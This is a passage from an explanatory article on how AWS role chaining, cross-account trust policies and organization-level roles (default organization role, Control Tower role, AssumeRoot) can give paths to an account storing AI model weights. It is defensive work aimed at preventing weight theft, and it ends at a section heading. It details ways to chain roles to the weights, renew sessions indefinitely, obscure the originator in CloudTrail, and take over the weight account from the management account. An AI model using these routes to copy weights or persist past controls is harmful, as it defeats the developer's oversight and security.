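# Role chaining and organization-wide trust in multi-account clouds that store AI model weights

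## What are cloud accounts, roles and organizations, and why give model weights an account of their own?

Role chaining and organization-wide trust are two ways that control of one cloud account can lead to control of another. They matter to AI developers because of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies them and has enough hardware can run the model without any controls the developer places on its own service. A developer that rents computing from a cloud provider often keeps the weights there too, and can put them in a separate account to keep a break-in elsewhere in the company from reaching them. How much protection this gives depends on which accounts the weight account trusts, which accounts those trust in turn, and what the company's central accounts can do in every account.

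The vocabulary here comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

### Accounts

An AWS account is a container for resources such as storage, databases and virtual machines, not a person's login. Each resource sits inside an account, and its full name includes that account's number. AWS calls the account the basic security boundary. Nothing in one account can use another's resources until someone explicitly allows it, even when the same company owns both. If a company runs its live product in one account and its tests in another, a program in the test account cannot read the live customer database unless somebody writes a rule that lets it.

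### Principals, roles and policies

Everything that happens inside an account starts as a request by a principal to perform an action on a resource. A principal is any identity that can make requests, such as a signed-in engineer or a program that fetches files unattended. AI agents are becoming principals too. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reported that, at its re:Invent conference, AWS announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials.

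A policy is a document that lists what is allowed or denied. AWS's Identity and Access Management (IAM) service checks policies to decide whether a request succeeds. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, a request is denied by default, an explicit "allow" can override that default, and an explicit "deny" in any policy overrides every "allow". The kind of policy people encounter first is the permission policy, which belongs to an identity and lists what that identity can do. For example, an engineer's permission policy might allow her to read the files in one storage bucket and nothing else.

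A role is also an identity, but it has no password or permanent key and doesn't belong to any one person. A principal that already has its own identity asks to take on, or "assume", the role. AWS's *IAM roles* explains that while the principal acts in the role, it gives up its own permissions and has the role's instead. For example, a company that hires an outside auditor with an AWS account could create a role that can read the billing records, and let the auditor's staff assume it when they need to. This is more sensible than creating a user and a password for the auditor.

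Such a role has two policies. Its permission policy defines what the role can do, in this case read the billing records. Its trust policy defines who may assume the role, in this case someone from the auditor's account. That person also needs a permission policy in the auditor's account that allows them to assume the role. AWS calls the account that holds the resource the trusting account, and the account that the user belongs to the trusted account.

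A trust policy can be broad or narrow. To trust every principal in an account, an administrator writes the account's number followed by the word "root", which is easy to misread as meaning only the root user, the login with full access that comes with each account. AWS's *How to use trust policies with IAM roles* warns that this form may let in more principals than the administrator intended, and recommends naming specific ones. In the auditor's case, the administrator would name one role in the auditor's account, so that an intern there with a different role would not be trusted.

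A principal that assumes a role receives temporary credentials. These last from a few minutes to twelve hours, and AWS stops accepting them once they expire. A virtual machine that runs a model can receive such credentials when it starts, so nobody has to leave a permanent key on its disk where a thief could find it.

Expiry limits how long a copied credential can be used, but it does little about an intruder who stays on the machine. The principal can request fresh credentials before the old ones expire, for as long as it still has permission. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* points out that on a virtual machine, the credentials are available to every application running there. An intruder who gets a program running on that machine can therefore use the role too, until someone notices. A role session can also assume a further role, which AWS calls role chaining.

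### Organizations

Companies with many accounts usually want to manage them from one place. AWS Organizations, a free service, lets them arrange accounts in a tree. The tree has a root at the top, accounts at the bottom, and organizational units in between, which are groups of accounts that can also hold smaller groups. It can be five levels deep, counting the root and the accounts. An AI developer might have one unit for research, with an account for each team, a second unit for the live product and a third for security tools. A rule that an administrator attaches to the research unit applies to every account in it, including accounts that join later.

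The account that creates an organization becomes its management account, and the company cannot later transfer that position to a different account. Administrators in the management account can create new accounts, invite existing ones, remove them, attach policies to any part of the organization's tree, and appoint other accounts as delegated administrators for particular services. AWS describes the management account as the "ultimate owner of the organization" and advises customers to keep their ordinary resources out of it. All other accounts are member accounts, and an account for model weights would normally be one of these. In each account created through the organization, AWS also places a role that lets the management account access it.

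An organization can restrict its member accounts with two types of policy. A service control policy (SCP) limits what principals in member accounts can do, for example by forbidding all of them to use a certain service. A resource control policy (RCP) limits what can be done to supported resources in member accounts, no matter who makes the request, for example by blocking identities outside the organization from accessing any storage bucket. Neither policy grants access, and AWS notes that neither applies to the management account.

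### The case for a weight account

If a developer keeps its weights in the large account where its researchers also work, it can still protect the weights with permission policies that let only certain roles read the bucket. But those policies have to be correct for every identity in the account, including those added later. For example, if an administrator creates a role for an unrelated data project and allows it to read "all buckets", that role can also read the weights.

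When the weights have their own account, the researchers' roles are in other accounts and have no access to it by default. An overly broad policy on one of those roles gives no access to anything in the weight account unless the weight account also allows it. Access within the weight account can be limited to a few people and programs, perhaps a handful of administrators and the software that writes and serves the files. AWS argues that dedicated accounts for sensitive data of any kind let a company restrict access at the account level instead of managing fine-grained permissions within one broad account.

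The policies also become easier to check. AWS gives the example of payment-card data, where a company finds it far easier to point an auditor to one account that holds everything the card industry's rules cover. A security team could do the same for weights: it would read the policies in one account, in an afternoon perhaps, and come away with a list of everyone outside it who has been let in. (Whether that list is complete is another matter.)

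A separate account also helps contain a break-in elsewhere. AWS describes "sandbox" accounts, which give engineers the most freedom to experiment and typically have no connection to internal data, and development accounts, which have a limited connection. That freedom brings untested code and loose permissions, so a stolen password or malicious software package would probably do its first damage in these accounts. An intruder who becomes the full administrator of a sandbox account can do anything in that account, but by default has no access to the weight account's storage.

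This advice is old and fairly uncontroversial. AWS's *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using accounts* rates the risk of not separating work of different sensitivity as "High". But AWS argues from design and gives no measurements, and its examples are card numbers and personal data. The advice seems to suit the weights of a finished model well, since they are a small number of very large files with few legitimate readers. It suits a model still in training less well, because the training job constantly saves and reloads the weights and so needs broad, permanent access to wherever they are stored.

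An account that stores model weights has to let at least one other account read them, or the weights are useless. AWS claims only that isolation can reduce or eliminate the effect of one account's problems on the others, and which it does depends on the exceptions made to that isolation.

### One ordinary read

The most ordinary exception is when a developer serves its model to customers from a reader account. The servers there act in a role we'll call ModelServer. The weights are in the weight account, in a bucket of Amazon's Simple Storage Service (S3), encrypted with a key that the developer manages through AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). A server needs the weights file when it starts up.

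The server requests the file using ModelServer's temporary credentials. Because the principal and the bucket are in different accounts, AWS evaluates the request once for each account. In the reader's account, it checks ModelServer's permission policy. In the weight account, it checks the bucket policy, which is attached to the bucket and lists who may do what with its contents. The request goes ahead only if both evaluations return "allow".

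AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* gives the example of Carlos, a developer who wants to save a file in another account's production bucket. He first tries the bucket for production logs by mistake, and the request fails because his own role has a policy that denies him access to anything with "log" in its name. When he tries the correct bucket, the request succeeds because both accounts allow it. The bucket policy lets Carlos's role create and edit files but not delete them, so a bucket's owner controls both who can use it from another account and what they can do there.

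Reading encrypted weights requires a further check. S3 encrypted the file with a data key, and it stores that data key next to the file, encrypted under the KMS key. According to AWS, to read the file, S3 sends the encrypted data key to KMS, which decrypts it and returns it so that S3 can decrypt the file. Every KMS key has exactly one key policy, and nobody has any permission on the key unless it is explicitly granted, not even the account's root user or the person who created the key. So the key policy has to let ModelServer decrypt, and ModelServer's permission policy has to allow it too.

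| Policy | Where it sits | What the read requires of it |
|---|---|---|
| ModelServer's permission policy | Reader account | Allows reading the file and decrypting with the key |
| Bucket policy | Weight account | Allows the reader account, or ModelServer, to read the file |
| Key policy | Weight account | Allows the reader account, or ModelServer, to decrypt |
| SCP, if one applies | On the reader account or above it | Leaves both actions open to ModelServer |
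| RCP, if one applies | On the weight account or above it | Leaves the bucket and the key open to this request |

The developer has to use a key that it manages itself, because AWS does not let customers share files across accounts if the files are encrypted with one of AWS's default managed keys. Only the account that created the key can change the key's policy, so that policy is a good place to restrict access tightly. In the sample policies in AWS's *Why do cross-account users receive Access Denied errors*, the bucket policy allows access to a whole outside account, while the key policy allows only one role. Reading the files requires permission from both policies, so only that role can read them.

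The encryption protects the weights if someone steals the disks, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has compromised an authorized reader such as ModelServer. ModelServer never handles the key. It requests a file and receives readable weights, as does anyone else acting as ModelServer. The encryption only adds another permission check, which a compromised reader passes.

The developer could instead put a role inside the weight account for ModelServer to assume before it reads the weights. The two-sided check then applies when ModelServer assumes the role, and the role's trust policy grants the weight account's permission. The read itself involves only a role and a bucket in the same account, so the bucket policy need not mention any outside account. A reviewer who read only the bucket and key policies would therefore miss the reader account.

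### Who writes the other half?

Both arrangements require permission from two accounts, but the weight account's administrators control only one of those permissions, and the reader account's administrators control the other. According to AWS's *Allowing users in other accounts to use a KMS key* (2026), the key policy determines who can have access, and the policies in the outside account determine who does have it. If the key policy names the whole reader account, administrators there can pass the permission on to any user or role they like, without approval from the weight account's administrators.

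Naming only ModelServer is better because the reader account's administrators then cannot extend the access to a different role. But ModelServer has its own trust policy in the reader account. That policy may let a deployment tool from a third account, or an on-call engineer who logs in through a fourth, assume the role. None of this appears in the weight account, where the policies look as strict as they did when someone reviewed them. Those policies name the accounts that the weight account trusts directly, but they don't list everyone who can act as those accounts.

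## How does one role lead to another across accounts?

Suppose the developer has ModelServer assume a role in the weight account, called WeightReader, before it reads the weights. ModelServer's trust policy also lets a deployment tool assume the ModelServer role, so that the tool can test a new server's permissions before customers use the server. The tool runs in a third account, the tooling account, under a role called Deployer. Priya, an engineer with a user in the tooling account, can also assume Deployer in case a release goes wrong at night.

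Each of these permissions has a sensible purpose, but together they let Priya get the weights in three steps by role chaining, even though nobody decided to give them to her.

### Three roles in three accounts

Priya sends each request to AWS's Security Token Service, which issues temporary credentials. She first asks for the Deployer role in her own account. AWS's *AssumeRole* lists two ways to permit this. An administrator can name her in Deployer's trust policy, or can trust the whole account in that policy and attach a permission policy to her user.

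The service returns an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token. Anyone who holds all three can make requests as Deployer until the credentials expire.

She uses Deployer's credentials to request the ModelServer role in the reader account. Because this request crosses an account boundary, both sides have to allow it. If they do, she receives new credentials with ModelServer's permissions and none of Deployer's. She uses these to request the WeightReader role, which both sides also allow because the servers make the same request whenever they start. WeightReader's credentials let her download the weights.

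| Request | Caller's side | Role's side | Caller as logged in the role's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya assumes Deployer | Her permission policy, unless the trust policy names her | Deployer's trust policy | Priya |
| Deployer assumes ModelServer | Deployer's permission policy | ModelServer's trust policy | The tooling account's number and an ID for the Deployer session |
| ModelServer assumes WeightReader | ModelServer's permission policy | WeightReader's trust policy | The reader account's number and an ID for the ModelServer session |

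The earlier credentials keep working until they expire, so Priya (or a thief who has copied them from her laptop) can hold all three sets at once. A caller can also request fewer permissions than a role allows by attaching an AWS session policy. The new session has only the permissions that appear in both the role's policy and the session policy. This is good practice for a deployment tool, but an intruder would leave the session policy out.

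### What the weight account's log shows

CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, records the last request in both the reader account and the weight account. The weight account's entry describes the caller as another AWS account and gives its number and an internal ID. Later entries, for actions taken in the session, identify only the role, which AWS describes as "Role identity only (no user)". The weight account can also see the session's name, but the caller chooses it, and Priya could use any name unless a policy restricts the choice.

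An investigator has to work backwards to find Priya. AWS explains that a shared event ID links the two accounts' log entries for the same request. The investigator can therefore use the weight account's entry to find the one in the reader account, which identifies the ModelServer session. The investigator then does the same to get from the reader account to the tooling account, and finds Priya's name in the log there. This works only if all three accounts' logs were kept and the investigator can access them.

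Failed attempts to assume a role in another account are harder to see than successful ones. AWS doesn't log the denial in the account that owns the role, so the weight account's security team could miss repeated attempts from the reader account if it checked only its own log.

### Why trust passes along the chain

AWS doesn't formally treat trust as transitive. If Priya tried to assume WeightReader directly from Deployer, AWS would refuse because WeightReader's trust policy doesn't list Deployer. But once she has ModelServer's credentials, AWS treats her as ModelServer.

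A trust policy can set conditions on properties of the caller that AWS lists, including its account, organization, tags and full name, and when the service issued its credentials. According to a copy of AWS's definitions on docs.rs, which hosts documentation for Rust software, the full name for a role session is the name of the role, not of the user who assumed it. So a condition that requires the caller to be ModelServer accepts both a server and Priya, once either has assumed that role.

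Trust is therefore transitive in practice. The last trust policy normally checks the immediate caller, and each earlier step depends on policies that someone else wrote. But every step must work. If Deployer's permission policy didn't allow it to assume ModelServer, Priya's chain would stop there, whatever the other policies allowed.

### Trusting an account or trusting a role

The weight account's administrators could write WeightReader's trust policy to trust the whole reader account, or only ModelServer. If they trust the whole account, its administrator chooses which users there can assume the role, according to AWS's *Grant a user permissions to switch roles*. A key policy that names the whole account hands over the decision about access in the same way.

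That administrator may have made the choice long ago, without thinking about weights. AWS warns that if a user's permission policy allows assuming "*", meaning any role, the user can assume every role in any account that trusts the user's account. An engineer in the reader account might have been given such a policy two years ago for convenience. If WeightReader trusts the whole account, that engineer can assume the role as soon as it is created.

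AWS advises naming specific principals, but its reference page for the request describes a cross-account role as "usually set up to trust everyone in an account". A team that copies the usual pattern will therefore start with a role that trusts the whole account.

If the trust policy names only ModelServer, AWS refuses every other role in the reader account, whatever permissions those roles have. AWS also ties the trust to ModelServer's internal ID, so if somebody deletes ModelServer and creates a new role with the same name, the new role can't assume WeightReader. An administrator can instead trust the whole account and add a condition on the caller's name. That condition compares only names, so a re-created ModelServer would pass, and a reviewer could easily miss this difference.

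Naming ModelServer shuts out the engineer with the old "*" policy, but it does nothing about Priya, who arrives as ModelServer.

### The one-hour limit

An administrator can set a role's maximum session length to as much as 12 hours. When one role is used to assume another, AWS limits the new session to one hour regardless of that setting, and a request for a longer session fails. AWS's support article *Can I increase the duration of the IAM role chaining session?* confirms that customers can't raise the limit.

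The one-hour limit applies to each set of credentials, and Priya can request another set. She reached Deployer from her own user, which AWS doesn't count as chaining, so that session could last up to 12 hours if Deployer's settings allow it. During that time, she can start a new ModelServer session whenever the last one expires. A program running on a server can keep its access even longer, because AWS automatically renews the credentials that its computing services provide, and the program can use them to assume WeightReader repeatedly.

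An intruder who has stolen only a temporary session, with no user behind it, could keep it going indefinitely by switching between two roles that can each assume the other. *Persistent AWS access with role chain juggling* (2020) describes how testers at SpecterOps, a security company, found temporary credentials in a publicly accessible log while testing a client's defenses. The credentials expired after an hour. The testers then built two such roles in a test environment to see what would happen. They expected AWS to detect the circle and return the old expiry time, but each assumption gave them a new hour. SpecterOps added that a longer circle, such as one of three roles, would also work.

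SpecterOps acknowledged that mutual trust between roles may sound far-fetched, but thought such circles of trust were likely to build up as a company's AWS environment grows. That is plausible, though SpecterOps did not report how often it had found one.

The experiment is six years old, but AWS's current documentation suggests that it would still work. AWS's *Methods to assume a role* says a session can assume its own role again if the role's trust policy trusts either the role itself or its account. One role could therefore be enough for renewal, and a trust policy that covers the role's whole account may allow this unintentionally. The page gives a limit on the length of each session but mentions none on renewals. *AWS STS Role Chaining*, which documents a detection rule from the security software company Elastic, also describes chaining as a way to keep access, because each assumption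 brings a new token. The rule raises an alert the first time it detects one role assuming another.

### Does the limit apply in the console?

AWS's documentation appears to contradict itself about whether the one-hour limit applies to switching roles in the console, the website where people manage their accounts. The page on session limits says it does. But AWS's *Switch from a user to an IAM role (console)* says the console authorizes every switch with the person's original credentials. If Priya switches to one role and then to another, AWS checks whether Priya can assume the second role and ignores the first, so this doesn't seem to be chaining. The support article says the limit applies only to the command line and to requests from programs, and an older AWS text stated that the console "doesn't support role chaining".

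Akaike (2026), in *[Tip] AWS CLI's AssumeRole and Management Console switch role (with multi-session disabled)*, found by accident that a role chain that worked from the command line failed in the console. A user in one account could assume a role in a second, which could assume a role in a third. In the console, the first switch succeeded but the second failed because the last role trusted the middle role and not the user. Akaike notes that the problem doesn't occur when the console's multi-session option, which lets one browser hold several identities at once, is on.

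The two AWS pages probably describe people who sign in differently, which would make both pages correct, though AWS doesn't say this. Someone who signs in as an IAM user starts with a user's credentials, so switching to a role isn't chaining. In AWS's example, a user who has been signed in for 8 of 12 hours switches to a role with a 10-hour maximum and gets a 4-hour session, which is longer than the one-hour limit on chaining would allow. But people who sign in through a company directory, or through AWS's own sign-in service for employees, assume a role when they sign in. Their "original credentials" already belong to a role, so their first switch is a chain and the one-hour limit applies.

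A failed test in the console doesn't prove that a trust path is closed. If an auditor tries Priya's route there and the last role switch fails, the same route may still work from the command line.

### What travels with the caller

Four AWS features could give the weight account more information about who started a role chain, or at least add a requirement that they must meet.

**Source identity** comes closest to solving the problem. It is a short piece of text, such as a username, that an administrator can require when someone assumes a role. AWS (2021) introduced it so that customers could identify the person or program behind an action, even after role chaining, without combining logs from several accounts. Nobody can change the value during the session, and it carries over to each later role. If Priya's session starts with "Priya" and she later supplies a different name, AWS denies the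 request.

A trust policy can also check the source identity. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* describes two developers, Saanvi and Diego, who use one role to assume another in a different account. The second role's trust policy accepts the first role only if the source identity is one of those two names. This is an exception to the rule that only the immediate caller matters. If WeightReader's trust policy had such a condition, Priya's chain would fail at the last step.

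AWS doesn't control the text of a source identity, so the weight account has to rely on whoever set it first, which may be a sign-in system or an account that other people run. At each step between accounts, both the caller's permission policy and the next role's trust policy have to allow the source identity, or the request fails. Source identity also suits people better than servers, because a server could give its program's name when it assumes WeightReader, but an intruder on the same server could give that name too.

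**Session tags** are labels such as "Department = Engineering" that a caller attaches to a session. According to AWS, they don't pass to the next session unless the caller marks them as transitive. In AWS's example, a user assumes three roles in sequence and marks two tags as transitive in the first request. Both tags reach the third session, but a tag attached to the second role itself doesn't, because only session tags can be transitive. Later callers can't replace an inherited tag, so a trust policy could use one to recognize where a chain began. The tag's reliability again depends on who sets it. AWS warns that accounts outside a customer's control may manage tags differently, and that people who can change tags might gain unintended access.

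**External IDs** help prevent a company that assumes roles in many customers' accounts from being tricked into acting in the wrong one. For example, a cost-monitoring company might have access to hundreds of accounts. It gives each customer a different ID, and the customer's trust policy requires that ID. AWS checks it only in the request to assume that role and doesn't pass it to later roles. Anyone who can view the role's trust policy can read the ID, so it doesn't work as a password. An external ID on WeightReader would stop someone from assuming the role by mistake, but it probably wouldn't stop someone who had taken over a server that has to supply the ID.

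**Multi-factor authentication (MFA)** requires a person to prove who they are in a second way, such as with a code from a phone. A trust policy can require MFA, and AWS then denies the request if the code is missing or out of date. But users need a code only where a policy requires one. The security company Praetorian studied chains in which a user enters a code once and then uses the resulting credentials to assume one role after another. It had met a team that didn't know its users could do this, and in 2022 it reported to AWS that the documentation on one of the requests involved was inconsistent. Priya might therefore have to enter a code for Deployer but not for any role she assumes afterwards. The developer can't easily add the requirement to WeightReader, because servers assume that role when nobody is there to enter a code.

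If a user signs in with MFA and then assumes a role, CloudTrail marks the role's actions as authenticated with MFA. AWS cautions that this record is separate from what AWS requires when it evaluates the role's requests, so the mark doesn't show that any policy on the weight account's side required MFA.

### Taking over a role without being trusted

Priya used each role as its policies allow. Other people may be able to control a role that doesn't trust them.

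One way to gain a role's access is to change the code that runs as that role. Services such as AWS Lambda, which runs small programs on demand, assume a role and pass its temporary credentials to the program. The role's trust policy needs to name only the AWS service, but anyone who can change the program can decide what it does with those credentials. For example, a contractor might have permission to update the software that serves the model but not to assume any role. The contractor could still change the software to send the weights elsewhere after loading them.

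The weight account would record ModelServer assuming WeightReader when a server starts, as it does every day. Banning role chaining between people's roles, in the spirit of Trend Micro's advice to minimize or avoid chaining, wouldn't help because the contractor never has to assume a role. The one-hour limit wouldn't help either, because the server renews its access as usual.

The other way is to edit the role's trust policy. If an administrator of the reader account can edit ModelServer's trust policy, she can add her own role to it, assume ModelServer, and then assume WeightReader. After the edit this is ordinary role chaining, but a reviewer who read every trust policy beforehand would not have found the path. AWS notes that CloudTrail records these edits as UpdateAssumeRolePolicy and includes the new policy in the entry. Someone has to look for the entry in the reader account, because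 the edit happens there.

A list of everyone who can act as ModelServer has to include the principals named in its trust policy, the people who can edit that policy, and the people who can change the software that runs as ModelServer. The last group may well be the largest, because at many companies it includes everyone who can get a change into the serving code.

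## What can the management account do inside the weight account?

An administrator of the management account can often become an administrator of the weight account in one step, without going through the reader account or the tooling account. A reviewer could therefore list everyone who can act as ModelServer or WeightReader and still miss the management account's administrators. The weights team may never have agreed to this access, because the permission has usually existed since the weight account was created.

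### The default organization role

When a company creates an account through AWS Organizations, AWS adds a role to it, which is named OrganizationAccountAccessRole unless the company chooses another name. AWS explains that this default organization role has full administrative permissions in the new account and trusts every principal in the management account. The role gives the company a way to set up the account, since AWS Organizations creates no other identity there apart from the root user.

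A principal in the management account still needs permission to assume the default role. For example, an accountant might have a login there to read invoices, because the management account pays the whole organization's bills. The role's trust policy covers her, but she can't assume the role unless a permission policy in the management account allows it. An administrator there can attach such a policy to a group of users, limit it to one member account, and optionally require MFA or a particular range of network addresses.

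A careless permission does more damage in the management account than in the reader account. A management-account user who is allowed to assume "*" can assume the default role in every account that has one.

Someone who assumes the default role in the weight account is an administrator inside it. Like WeightReader, she can read the bucket even if the bucket policy doesn't mention her. If the policy explicitly denies her, she can edit it. The encryption key is a better obstacle, since its policy might let only WeightReader decrypt. But she can get around that with one more edit, by adding herself to WeightReader's trust policy and then assuming that role.

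### Accounts that join by invitation

An existing account doesn't receive the default role when it joins an organization. According to AWS, the company can create an equivalent role to give the management account the same access it would have to an account created in the organization. In AWS's manual instructions, an administrator of the invited account creates a role that trusts the management account's number and attaches full administrator permissions to it.

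A developer could therefore open a standalone account for its weights, invite it into the organization and never create the role. This removes the management account's ready-made way in, but others remain. Weston and Frichette point out in *AWS Organizations Defaults & Pivoting* that someone with enough permission in the management account can still get into an invited account through IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for employees.

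### The Control Tower role

Many companies set up their organization with AWS Control Tower, which creates accounts and applies common rules and logging to them. According to AWS, when Control Tower creates an account, it has AWS Organizations name the administrator role AWSControlTowerExecution. This role also has full administrator permissions, and in AWS's troubleshooting instructions its trust policy covers the whole management account. A reviewer who searched the weight account only for the usual name would miss this role.

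The role must exist in every account that Control Tower manages, which AWS calls an enrolled account. To enroll a single existing account, someone first creates the role there. But when an administrator puts a whole organizational unit under Control Tower, the service creates the role in all the unit's accounts, according to AWS. An invited weight account that began with no such role could acquire one this way, perhaps years later, because of a decision about its organizational unit. Control Tower deletes the role if someone unenrolls the account.

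Both people and the service can use this role. In AWS's *Step 1. Create the required role*, a person signed in to the management account switches to it to set up another role. AWS also describes programs in the management account that assume the first role to configure new accounts.

Tightening the role's trust policy, for instance by adding a condition on who may assume it, would work only temporarily, as Mayo (2023) explains in *Control Tower Pivoting Using the Default Role*. Control Tower would report the change as "drift", a departure from its standard setup, and repairing the drift would remove the condition. Mayo prefers to keep permissions in the management account narrow. A company can also attach a permissions boundary, which caps what a user or role can do, to identities in that account that have no reason to assume the role. The weight account's administrators depend on colleagues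 in the management account for both defenses.

Mayo also notes that Control Tower limits the role's sessions to one hour, but that an intruder could copy a lot of data in that time.

### Centralized root access

Both roles are visible in the weight account. Centralized root access, which AWS announced in November 2024 (AWS, 2024), needs no role there.

A company with a hundred accounts traditionally had a hundred root users to protect. With centralized root access, it can delete the root passwords and keys of its member accounts, and new accounts start without any. This improves security because those accounts have no root credentials for an intruder to steal. The company then needs another way to do the few jobs that used to require the root user.

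AWS provides limited root access to member accounts through a request called AssumeRoot. A principal in the management account, or in the delegated administrator account for IAM, gives a member account's number and chooses one task. AWS then issues root credentials that work only for that task and last at most 15 minutes. The company must have turned the feature on, and the principal needs explicit permission to make the request. The management account's root user can't make the request.

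DeJesus, in *Exploring AWS STS AssumeRoot*, notes that an AssumeRoot request targets an account, whereas an ordinary AssumeRole request targets a role. The weight account's administrators therefore have no trust policy they could narrow to block these sessions.

| Task | What the session permits | Use to someone who wants the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Audit root credentials | Checking whether the root user has a password, keys or MFA devices | Information only |
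| Delete root credentials | Removing all of these | None directly, though it can lock out the root user |
| Allow password recovery | Making it possible to reset the root password | Full control, for someone who can also read the root user's email |
| Unlock a bucket | Listing buckets, and reading, replacing or deleting a bucket policy | Depends on the bucket's other protections |
| Unlock a queue | Viewing and deleting the policy on a message queue | Probably none |

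### What a root session can do to the bucket

AWS designed the bucket task for cases where someone writes a bucket policy that denies everyone access, including the administrators who would have to fix it. In the console, the task only deletes the policy, and an AWS blog post about the feature describes it the same way. But AWS's full instructions for the command line and for programs also list reading the policy and replacing it, and they don't mention any check that the existing policy is faulty. A defender should assume that a root session can replace the policy.

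Adding an explicit deny to the bucket policy doesn't help, because the root user of the account that owns the bucket can always replace or delete the policy, according to AWS's reference pages for those two operations.

The task doesn't include opening the files. Suppose the weights bucket has a policy that lets ModelServer in the reader account read the files and denies access to most roles in the weight account. Deleting the policy would cut off ModelServer, which the developer would soon notice because new servers couldn't load the model. It would also remove the denials, so a role in the weight account with permission to read all buckets could read the files.

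Replacing the policy is more dangerous, because a new one could give access to an account the intruder controls. If the developer encrypted the weights with its own key, that account still couldn't read them, because the key has a separate policy that none of the five tasks lets a root session change. This is another reason to name specific roles in the key policy.

AWS suggests automating the bucket task so that when somebody approves a support ticket, a program opens a root session and deletes the policy. That seems reasonable for ordinary buckets, but it would let anyone who can approve a ticket delete the weights bucket's policy, so the developer should probably exclude the weight account from this automation.

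Password recovery could give an intruder control of much more than a bucket policy. DeJesus tried it in a test organization, simulating an intruder who had stolen a management-account administrator's keys. The root session made it possible to reset the member account's root password, but AWS sends the reset link to the root user's email address. Someone who could open that email would gain lasting control of the account, with no 15-minute limit. DeJesus thought an intruder would find the inbox harder to get than the keys, but that depends on the company. If the same shared mailbox receives the root email for every account, many people may be able to open it. The developer should also check who can change the address.

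An SCP can block all of this. According to AWS's support site, an SCP that denies the root user all access also blocks centralized root sessions. The developer could attach one to the weight account, and it would work until someone in the management account removed it.

### Why the management account is a root of trust

AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* lists "any action performed by the management account" among the things that SCPs can't restrict.

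The management account's exemption from SCPs does not cover an administrator who assumes the default role in the weight account, because she is then acting as a role in a member account. An SCP could forbid that role to read the weights, but she could go back to her own identity, detach the SCP and assume the role again. An RCP on the weights bucket applies to her requests whichever identity she uses, but she can remove that too.

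She can also turn off SCPs for the whole organization instead of finding the right policy. AWS then detaches all of them at once, and turning SCPs back on doesn't reattach them. She could also remove the weight account from the organization, so the organization's policies would no longer apply to it.

This exemption is easy to overlook when writing a defense. *Assume Root into Organization Member Account*, a May 2026 entry in AWS's catalog of attack techniques, describes an intruder who uses stolen management account credentials to open root sessions in other accounts. One of its suggested defenses is an SCP that allows only a designated emergency role to request root sessions. Under AWS's rules, that SCP would restrict callers in a delegated administrator account but not the intruder in this scenario, who is calling from the management account.

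The management account can also create access that didn't exist before. It can turn on trusted access for an AWS service, which lets that service work in every account in the organization. Such services often act through service-linked roles, which SCPs can't restrict either. For example, once Control Tower has trusted access, it can create roles, manage resources and read data in any of the organization's accounts, including accounts not enrolled in Control Tower. The management account can also make a third account a delegated administrator, which gives that account some of this access.

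The weight account may also be unable to leave the organization. AWS's *Best practices for the management account* recommends an SCP that stops member accounts from leaving the organization or closing themselves, and organizations created in the console after July 10, 2026 get it automatically. This is a sensible defense against an intruder who takes over a member account and wants to escape the organization's rules, but it also means the weight account's administrators can't remove it from the management account's authority unless the management account or a delegated administrator allows it.

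For these reasons, the management account is a root of trust, a component that others must rely on because nothing in the same system can constrain it. The developer can limit who gets into the management account and monitor what they do there. Moving the weight account to a separate organization would make it depend on that organization's management account instead.

### Does deleting the default role remove the access?

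Even if the weight account's administrators deleted the default role, the management account could still get in by the other routes if someone met their conditions.

| Remaining route | What it requires | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Control Tower role | An enrolled account and permission to assume the role | Full administrator access |
| Another role that trusts the management account, such as one for a deployment tool | Permission to assume it | Whatever the role allows, often everything |
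| IAM Identity Center | The service in use, and permission to assign people to accounts | Up to full administrator access |
| A service that installs resources across accounts, such as CloudFormation StackSets | Trusted access for the service, and permission to use it | A new role with permissions that the intruder chooses |
| Root session for a bucket | Centralized root access, permission to call AssumeRoot, and no SCP that blocks it | Control of the bucket policy for up to 15 minutes |
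| Root password recovery | The same, plus no existing root credentials and access to the root email | Lasting control as the root user |

A full administrator of the management account can meet most of these conditions alone, so deleting the default role is only an inconvenience to her. She can turn on a service that is off and grant herself a permission she lacks. The main exception is the root email, since its inbox may be outside AWS.

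Removing the default role makes more difference for people and programs with less power. An engineer in the management account who has an old permission to assume "*", and few other permissions, could have used the default role to take over the weight account. Without that role, she has no route in unless the Control Tower role or a similar one is also there. A full administrator can still get in but has to do more, such as creating a new assignment in Identity Center, so anyone watching the logs has a better chance of noticing.

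Deleting the role is therefore worthwhile if nothing else needs it, but a company that uses it for repairs or deployment tools would have to set up a replacement first. Even after deletion, a count of the accounts that can reach the weights should include the management account.

### What runs in the management account

AWS advises customers to keep ordinary resources and programs out of the management account and to use it only for tasks that require it. It also recommends allowing access only to people who need to change the organization, and reviewing every month or quarter who has the account's email address, password, MFA device and phone number.

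Some tools have to be in the management account anyway. According to AWS's *Org Management account*, Control Tower works from that account, and so does IAM Identity Center by default, although a company can delegate most of Identity Center's administration to another account. AWS recommends setting permissions so that the administrators of one of these services can't access the others.

Deployment pipelines are harder to reconcile with the advice. A pipeline automatically applies changes that someone has approved. AWS offers one, Landing Zone Accelerator, for configuring many accounts at once. AWS's *Administrative role* says the tool needs an administrator role in every account it manages and can use the default organization role for this. For a custom role, the text calls for a trust policy that covers the role the tool's build jobs use, but its sample policy trusts the whole management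 account. A company that copied the sample would give each account another administrator role as broadly trusted as the default one.

Suppose the AI developer runs a pipeline like this in its management account and keeps the configuration in a code repository. Only four people can sign in to the management account, and the quarterly review confirms this. But thirty infrastructure engineers can change the repository, and the pipeline applies their changes as an administrator of every account, including the weight account. If nobody else has to approve the change, any of these engineers, or someone who has stolen an engineer's password, could add a role to the weight account that lets an outside account read the weights.

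The contractor who could change ModelServer's software had the same kind of power, but only within ModelServer's permissions. The pipeline has full control of the weight account. None of the thirty engineers appears in a review of who can sign in to the management account.

The developer could exclude the weight account from the pipeline and configure that account separately. This would work only if the pipeline's role could no longer assume an administrator role in the weight account. Otherwise, an engineer could add the account back. Alternatively, the developer could move the pipeline to a member account. SCPs would then apply to the pipeline, but that member account would also need administrator access to the weight account.

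## Which delegated administrator accounts can reach every other account?

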